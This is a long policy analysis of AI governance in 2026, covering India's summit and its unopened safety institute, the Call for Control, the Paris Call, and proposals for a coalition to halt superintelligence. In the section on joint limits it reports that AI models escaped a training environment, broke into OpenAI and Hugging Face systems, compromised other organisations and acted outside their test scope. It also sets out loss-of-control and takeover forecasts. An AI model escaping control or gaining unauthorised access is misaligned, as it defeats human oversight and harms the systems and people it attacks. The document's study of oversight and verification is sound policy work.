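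AI companies, some of them Indian, voluntarily agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. They kept "flexibility" over which tools and evaluation methods to use in that testing, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Ravindran says that the organisers kept the commitments light and that two companies still declined to sign. He values the usage data because governments need to know which tasks people hand to AI to tell which jobs are about to change.

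The summit was more successful at raising money. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them. But Reliance's $110 billion covers seven years and Adani's $100 billion runs to 2035, so much of that money would arrive long after Vaishnaw's two years.

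### The charge that India diluted safety

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors. None of those discussions made it into the official outcome. Some policymakers said the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, and Brookings, which admires much of India's approach to AI, makes a similar comparison. Nolan also criticizes the Declaration on access, India's own priority, because it calls for fair access but avoids the fact that a handful of countries and companies control the means of building frontier models.

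Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* also focuses on the countries that India wanted to help. It argues that giving every government technical tools for checking AI is necessary but not enough, because governments also need the laws and institutions to act on what the tools find.

Ravindran rejects the idea that the summit sidelined safety, and says that more than 60% of its events dealt with it. But he counts sessions on access and cross-border collaboration, so he assumes that work on access is work on safety, which is the point in dispute. His case for broad participation is better. His group wrote a guidance note on AI governance that lists issues every national policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Twenty-two countries supported it, and he says that almost none of them would have backed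 a prescriptive version.

The United States endorsed the Declaration from the New Delhi summit, although it had refused to join the statement from the Paris summit in 2025. Before the endorsement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings reads the endorsement as a possible sign that the Trump administration will accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. China also signed the Declaration, and few documents on AI have both countries' signatures.

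But neither power had to give anything up. Both had already joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. New Delhi got three times as many countries to sign a text that doesn't mention risk. Washington's openness has not extended to frontier models since then. In October 2026 it was still rejecting any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*.

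The summit's safety projects have also made slow progress. In June, four months after the summit, the Trusted AI Commons had not yet opened. Ravindran said it had too little money to develop anything itself, so it would start as a repository for other people's work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed to direct its users there. He hopes the next summit, in Geneva, will bring "a broader commitment of resources". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any promises at all, and that he hoped binding agreements would follow. None has so far, and attendance remains the summit's main achievement.

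### What India can bargain with

India's most obvious asset is its market. Anthropic said during the summit that India had become its second-largest market. Ravindran suggests using entry to that market as leverage, as governments have done in other sectors. He also thinks India should negotiate access to the strongest models directly with Washington instead of with companies, because the American government increasingly decides who may use them. Asked what a fairer arrangement would look like, he said he had no good answer, and that a country of India's size should try to join the two leaders.

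If India shut American companies out of its market, Indian businesses would be hurt first. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud services on which India's AI runs, and that most Indian computers use American operating systems. A narrower condition would be more credible, such as requiring independent testing in Indian languages before a company sells to the government. India would need a body able to do that testing.

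India also has a large technical workforce, with more than six million people in its technology and AI sector, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Indians are the second-largest group of contributors to AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Stanford's 2025 ranking of national AI "vibrancy" put India third. Capital is much scarcer, and an engineer in Bengaluru may well work for an American company. The US invested about fifty times as much in AI as India did, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026).

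The third asset is digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and records that public services and companies share. Brookings presents India's use of it as a pragmatic way to gain some independence. India would add AI to services that already reach most of its people, in 22 languages, and would buy or borrow many of the underlying parts. Other developing countries could copy this approach more easily than they could copy a frontier laboratory, which gives India something to offer them.

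The government also pays for compute. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. Roughly 44% of that goes to computing capacity and 19% to building models. By June 2026 the mission had secured more than 45,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and it aims for 100,000. By August, 237 projects had used them at subsidised prices. In November MeitY unveiled three new Indian models. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a computer with no internet connection. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company supported by the mission, has built a model with 105 billion parameters and is working towards one with a trillion.

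Almost all of this depends on foreign chips. A minister told parliament in August that the programme "draws on globally sourced GPUs", and a change in American export rules could restrict the supply. So India's strengths are mostly on the demand side. It has many users, many developers and a state that can offer a product to hundreds of millions of people. This demand gives India influence only while it can switch suppliers, so it has a practical reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

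### An AI Safety Institute that has yet to open

MeitY announced an Indian AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and planned a "hub and spokes" design, in which the ministry would work with companies and research institutes around the country. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026. The institute had still not been formally set up in early October, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were under way and that there would be more after its "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

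Rudra Chaudhuri of Global Innovation Square, an Indian policy initiative, argues in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that India has no body devoted solely to testing the models companies release to its users. Products therefore reach one of the world's largest markets without an independent check, and the armed forces, which are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, would have to trust the companies that sell it. India has a voice in most of the forums writing standards, he says, but "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He wants an AI safety institute with the standing India gave its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948 and its space agency in 1969.

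At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Chaudhuri says that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can test against it.

India was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and it will have little to offer the network until it has testers. This is a serious gap in its strategy, because India says that safety means something different in poorer countries, and a working institute could produce test results to show this. Chaudhuri thinks the institute could become the first trusted body in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, but that the opportunity won't last long.

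Other parts of India's system are further along. The government released its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. In April 2026 MeitY set up a committee of expert advisers and a group to coordinate ministries, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Ravindran, who led the drafting of the guidelines, says they are as much about enabling AI as regulating it.

### Dealing with Washington, Beijing and the middle powers

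When the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it left India out but included India's three partners in the Quad, a security grouping with Australia, Japan and the United States. Swain argued in *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order* that the omission was deliberate, because Washington wanted partners with predictable policies and India had spent years trying to befriend everyone. He warned that exclusion at the start would have lasting consequences.

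India's absence lasted about two months. It joined on the sidelines of its own summit in February, as relations with Washington recovered from a dispute over Russian oil, and in November it also signed the San Francisco Declaration. India's hedging may have delayed its entry, but it doesn't seem to have kept India from becoming one of the leading members. The benefits of membership are less clear. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the November document by whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy. In one early test, membership did not earn India an exemption when its cyber agencies lost access to Mythos.

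India's AI links with China are commercial and much more limited. In November Sarvam began selling access to models including China's DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, as well as Google's Gemma. Critics objected because Sarvam receives public support to build an Indian model. Krishnan replied that hosting open-weight models in India broke none of the mission's principles and that the government was using some of these services itself, according to Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*. He had explained in October that proprietary models risk sending Indian data abroad, while an open model on an Indian server doesn't, whichever country it comes from. He described the policy as "a judicious mix" that preserves strategic autonomy, the long-standing Indian phrase for avoiding dependence on any one power.

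India has been slower to join other middle powers in setting limits. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories at its launch on 21 September, but none from India. On the same day, IT ministry officials told reporters why India would not slow its own work. They said "We are not at the frontier end of it" and that India had always meant to build applications and models for its own people. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports this as a reply to demands for a pause, which the Call does not make.

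The next day the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI must not create new divides and urged Global South countries to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion*. He did not say why India had stayed off the list. Those concerns don't seem to be a full explanation, because the Call partly addresses them. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and want countries in every region to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed it. American displeasure isn't a full explanation either, because Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration. One plausible reason is that mandatory testing before release would also apply to the Indian companies that MeitY is paying to build models,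 and India has no institute to test those models.

Indian officials have sounded more worried since then. On 7 October Shrivastava cited Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as proof of a "dire need" for regulation and guardrails. He also said that India and other countries should help write the rules, rather than leaving them to the United States and China. The next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation, covering safety and cybersecurity, within a month. MeitY had not released it by 6 December and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

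## Joint limits on frontier AI

India's government puts access to AI ahead of limits on it. The leaders of Finland and Norway want limits on the most capable models now and are trying to agree on some without waiting for the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of those models.

### Why act without Washington and Beijing

A model that a company trains in California can do harm in Kenya or Germany, whose governments have no say in how the company tests it. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made this risk concrete. In July a large group of OpenAI's models escaped from the environment in which the company was training them. They then broke into the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic later found that its own models had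 compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support for joint limits by writing that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

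The United States has mostly left it to the companies to prevent such incidents. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire by a former US government negotiator of enforceable security agreements with companies, criticizes the accord's wording. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears once, in a promise to meet regularly about standards.

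No federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Some states have passed such laws, but the bills in Congress have stalled. The administration reviews models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund calls voluntary only in name. These reviews give everyone some protection, but foreign governments, such as Norway's or Kenya's, have no right to see the results.

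Other governments have legal power over what companies sell in their territory, although they can't control what companies build in America. Alex Capri's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, published by the Asia Research Institute, argues that the superpowers have chosen rivalry over safety, so it now falls to middle powers in Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia to build a working international framework.

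Some people inside the American companies may agree. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy advocate, just back from California, who told a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that staff at several frontier developers were "very concerned" and wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate". The advocate said these staff doubted that their own government was acting in good faith. This is one anonymous person's account of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

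### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that warnings from people at AI companies had prompted the call, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders wrote that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The text on the Finnish president's website names no company or incident, though some press reports said the leaders cited the Hugging Face attack.

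The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They don't say who would make the testing mandatory, and no signatory promises to pass a law. In the events that prompted the Call, the OpenAI models escaped during training or testing, before any release, so a test required before release could have come too late to stop them. Better protocols for the testing itself might have helped.

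The Call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Sharing reports may be its most practical idea, because a flaw in one company's test environment may exist in another's. Anthropic discovered its July incidents only afterwards, and prompt reports from competitors might shorten such delays.

The leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a new body within the UN system, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. He left other forms open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it belonged to the UN, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*,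 which interprets this as a reference to Trump's scepticism about the organisation. Støre has also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, but he told Politico that the G7 and G20 were more focused than the UN and that he hoped they would take up the issue. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and endorsed the idea of an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

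The IAEA is an imperfect model for a coalition of middle powers, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members in 1957. Its inspectors also have an easier task, since they can weigh and seal uranium and plutonium. An AI agency would need to know which abilities count as dangerous and how to detect them. The Call specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026) and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of these.

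The leaders also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all publicly called for slower development earlier in September. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb said that he and Støre didn't see AI in apocalyptic terms, and named three worries: biological weapons designed with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and the lethal use of autonomous systems. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI, probably found a moderate text easier to sign. The Call is also much more moderate than proposals to ban superintelligence.

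Press reports counted between 20 and 22 signatory countries because the 22 names at launch included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries are more varied than the Nordic sponsorship suggests. They include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and three Gulf or South-East Asian states that are not democracies or are only partly democratic. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

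The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither did those of Italy, Poland, South Korea or Brazil. The coalition therefore launched without several of the largest middle-power economies and without Britain, which has the best-known testing institute. By late October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Call.

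### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron took a different approach by bringing companies into the agreement. On 9 November he met about 50 people, in person and by video, to follow up on talks between leaders and AI companies at June's G7 summit in Évian. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

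The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color gives the fullest account of its commitments, which fall under three headings:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for assessing frontier models. It will build on the network of AI safety institutes and cover cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
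- **Warnings.** The signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

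This is more specific than the September text. The liability clause matters most for a country that hosts no frontier developer, because it concerns who would compensate people there after an accident.

Six countries signed, and five of them had already backed the Call for Control. The ten companies that signed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did Britain and Japan, although their prime ministers had joined the meeting. Japan's Sanae Takaichi said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the bloc sets common rules for its members.

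| Signatures at launch | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both Calls | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, European Commission |
| Paris Call only | France |
| Neither | Britain, China, India, Japan, United States and others |

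The French presidency was generous in presenting the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, had already promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) itself lists those promises among the work it builds on.

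The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and several other sources support that criticism. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each company can still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Libnanews reported that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no penalties. Canada's technology press also questioned enforcement, and BetaKit added that the commitments might have little effect without the United States and China. The public repository is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, since anyone will be able to see whether it includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's results.

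### Safety tests as the price of market access

One way to enforce such promises is to make market access depend on keeping them. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this in a Project Syndicate commentary, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others would agree on the same safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Companies that met these requirements could sell in all the participating countries, and any that refused would be shut out of them.

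The countries' leverage comes from the size of their combined market. A developer can ignore a small country that demands an audit on its own, leaving that country's businesses with older models. Losing India, Japan and Europe together would cost it much more. A shared arrangement could also save a willing company money, because it would face one set of tests instead of a dozen. LaForge and Orr want the countries to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and run a common system for monitoring incidents. They suggest agreeing on red lines for frontier development at the Geneva summit in June 2027.

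The plan has serious gaps. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which LaForge and Orr name, had not signed the Call for Control at launch, and signing a voluntary statement is much easier than closing a market. A ban also does little about open-weight models, which people can run even where sales are illegal. And a condition that applies only to the product does not cover what happens in the laboratory, where the July incidents began. Governments could close the last gap by setting conditions for the company as well as the model. For example, a developer that hid an incident during training could lose the right to sell anything.

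The EU already has joint rules for frontier AI. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with the strictest rules for those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They don't need official approval before release. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

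Most leading developers have formally accepted the rules. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although it still has to obey the Act. None of these companies left the European market over the code, which is modest evidence for LaForge and Orr's idea. Signing doesn't prove compliance, however, and outsiders can't easily judge how well companies follow the code because the detailed safety reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

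Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks Europe should use the powers it has before it asks for new ones. He says politicians are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology, and that those companies can carry on for years while diplomats negotiate a global agreement. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws, and to hold developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. In his view, the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. His criticism applies most strongly to von der Leyen, who signed a call for mandatory testing and incident reporting while leading the only institution among the signatories that could already punish a frontier developer for neglecting either.

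### Britain and Canada offer to lead

Britain seems to have stayed off both lists because it wants a larger agreement. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said during the UN meetings in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global deal on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A broker has some reason not to sign one side's demands first, though Burnham has not given this as the explanation.

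Burnham became more urgent on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point", citing a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has access to companies' unreleased models, which gives its warnings some weight. It believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. Burnham added that attackers had used AI against Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous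 six months combined.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, which is close to the Call for Control. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait a year for the summit. His government is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain could pass that law without other countries' agreement.

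Few people know what form the compact will take. The Greek site Enikos, summarising a Politico report from early December, says Burnham probably won't make a substantial move when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami this month, and will begin with private talks. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", after the group of countries supporting Ukraine. Another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Politico notes that the Ukraine coalition has not yet produced a security plan after nearly two years of work.

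Canada has been more willing to sign. Carney signed the Call for Control, and his government joined the Paris Call, as did Cohere, the country's best-known AI company. At Chatham House in October, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, urged like-minded countries to form coalitions that would build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, is also based in Canada, and his organisation LawZero backed the Paris Call.

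Canada has little leverage of its own. At the Ottawa meeting in June, one policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that Canada needed a coalition to gain bargaining chips. The same adviser complained that little had come of Carney's Davos speech. According to BetaKit, Carney agreed at the G7 summit that week that the United States could lead an AI coalition, an idea that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed.

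### Whether limits can work without the two leaders

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", so American support would be hard to win.

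The objection matters more for some limits than for others. A coalition can make companies test their models, disclose information and report incidents as a condition of selling in its markets. This doesn't require American consent, only that the companies want the customers, and the EU has found that most do. Limits on training a model, or on using it inside the company that made it, would need American cooperation, because most of the data centres are in the United States and only the American government can send inspectors into them or shut them down. The recursive self-improvement that worries Britain's institute would happen inside companies, possibly long before they had a product to sell. So Krasodomski is right about the danger that Burnham stresses most, but a coalition could do more about the others.

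Supporters of joint limits reply that a coalition can prepare the rules and then draw the two powers in. Stubb says he wants to build momentum until both join, and believes safeguards would serve both countries' interests. A few signs suggest he could be right. Bessent attended the Paris meeting, even though his government didn't sign. Chinese regulators have called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, and have sent officials into AI companies to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo. Neither government objects to controlling its own companies, and the dispute is mostly about whether anyone else should have a say.

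Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel in September, but Delo points out that the two governments can't share much through it because the leading companies in both countries don't supply the information it would need. If the EU, Britain and other large markets made companies report incidents to them as a condition of sale, they would have some of that information and could offer it to Washington and Beijing in a common format. That would give both governments a reason to deal with the coalition.

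Rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing becomes too damaging, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). Governments in a hurry tend to turn to plans that already exist, so a coalition with agreed tests and a draft treaty could have far more influence then than in an ordinary year. But Washington and Beijing could also settle the terms between themselves and present them to everyone else.

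For this to work, the middle powers need a draft detailed enough to use, and they don't have one. Neither Call includes a capability threshold or a procedure for states to follow when a model crosses one. The EU's AI Act includes a numerical threshold, but it is for the amount of computing used to train a model, not for what the model can do.

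## A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Under the Call for Control, companies could keep building stronger models as long as they tested them and reported what went wrong. Alex Amadori and several co-authors, including Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, want middle powers to attempt something much harder, a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They designed the agreement to start without either country.

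### The forecast behind the proposal

An earlier forecast by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that AI will eventually automate the main steps of AI research. From then on, whoever has the best AI would also improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage would only grow, until the leader could overpower everyone else. The group expects such a race to end in one of three ways: one country wins and dominates the rest, humans lose control of the AI and it kills or permanently disempowers them, or a country that sees it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a war between great powers.

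A middle power has little chance of winning the race to superintelligence and can't stop it alone. It could ally with one superpower and hope for the best, which Amadori and co-authors call the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty. Forethought has the same worry, and its fallback is AI that would refuse orders to attack other states. Amadori and co-authors think it would be better to prevent superintelligence altogether.

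They concede that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. The case for sanctions and military threats would be much weaker, because no country would be about to gain a permanent lead.

### What members would ban at home

The authors mostly borrow their domestic rules. They say their agreement would complement a "verification framework" like the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants to halt superintelligence development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full treaty.

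The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and would face no restrictions below that. The ceiling is only a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes "systemic risk", and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the ceiling for its R1 model. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

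Members would enforce the ceiling by controlling chips, since frontier training takes thousands of them. They would find existing chips, track new ones, and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored sites. Intelligence and police agencies would search for hidden chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the monitored sites, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

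The treaty also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial but necessary. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would go unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing.

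Research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers, and checking that permitted training runs use only approved methods. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the programme until defectors described it.

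The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over many years. They accept that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

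### How members would press outsiders

The middle-power agreement adds a plan for getting reluctant countries to accept these rules. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members from the start, and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would increase in steps:

1. tighter export controls;
2. sanctions on particular targets;
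3. broad trade embargoes;
4. complete economic isolation.

Members would also recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that in extreme cases a member could claim a right of self-defence.

Members would agree on the red lines in advance and respond to each breach together. Outsiders would then know what to expect and could not single out one country for retaliation.

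The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show each other their willingness to join, without angering a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The authors think the threshold is within reach without American or Chinese support. After that, each new member would make it more costly to stay out. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and both might decide that cooperating was safer than racing.

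The population requirement is hard to meet. The 20 countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control at its launch have only about 6% of the world's people. The EU and India together would narrowly pass both tests, but India did not even sign the Call. Without India, the coalition would need many of the large developing countries, which would be giving up advanced AI before benefiting much from it.

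### MIRI's plan starts with Washington and Beijing

MIRI's proposed treaty would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The researchers expect most other states to follow because those states depend on the two countries for trade and technology. Other proposals also start with the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for them to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

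MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if many countries stayed out. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on Nvidia and other American companies, which design most AI chips, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. A coalition that controlled these steps could deny chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The coalition could also monitor its own data centres to stop outsiders from renting chips there over the internet.

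Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, since a few experts who emigrated could greatly help a project outside the coalition. Members would get access to supervised computing for useful applications, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

This argument gives only limited support to a coalition of middle powers. MIRI says it would be "virtually impossible" for outsiders to make the best chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. Without the two superpowers, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay new supplies of chips if they were willing to accept the consequences. But most of the world's AI compute is already in American data centres, where no export ban would affect it. The United States and China could probably also build more of the supply chain themselves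 within several years.

### Objections and replies

In a discussion of the proposal, one critic pointed out that the United States could pressure members separately and make an early exit attractive to each, whatever the coalition had promised about sharing costs. Amadori called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The suggested remedy was very heavy penalties for leaving. Similarly, MIRI's treaty would require a departing state to spend a year helping to disable its large chip clusters, and the state would still face action if it then raced towards superintelligence.

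Heavy penalties may also put governments off joining, and members would have to impose them while under the same American pressure that made a partner leave. Amadori's main answer is that members need "deep buy in" on the danger. Leaders would be hard to tempt away with a trade deal if they thought that even the best outcome would effectively end their state's independence.

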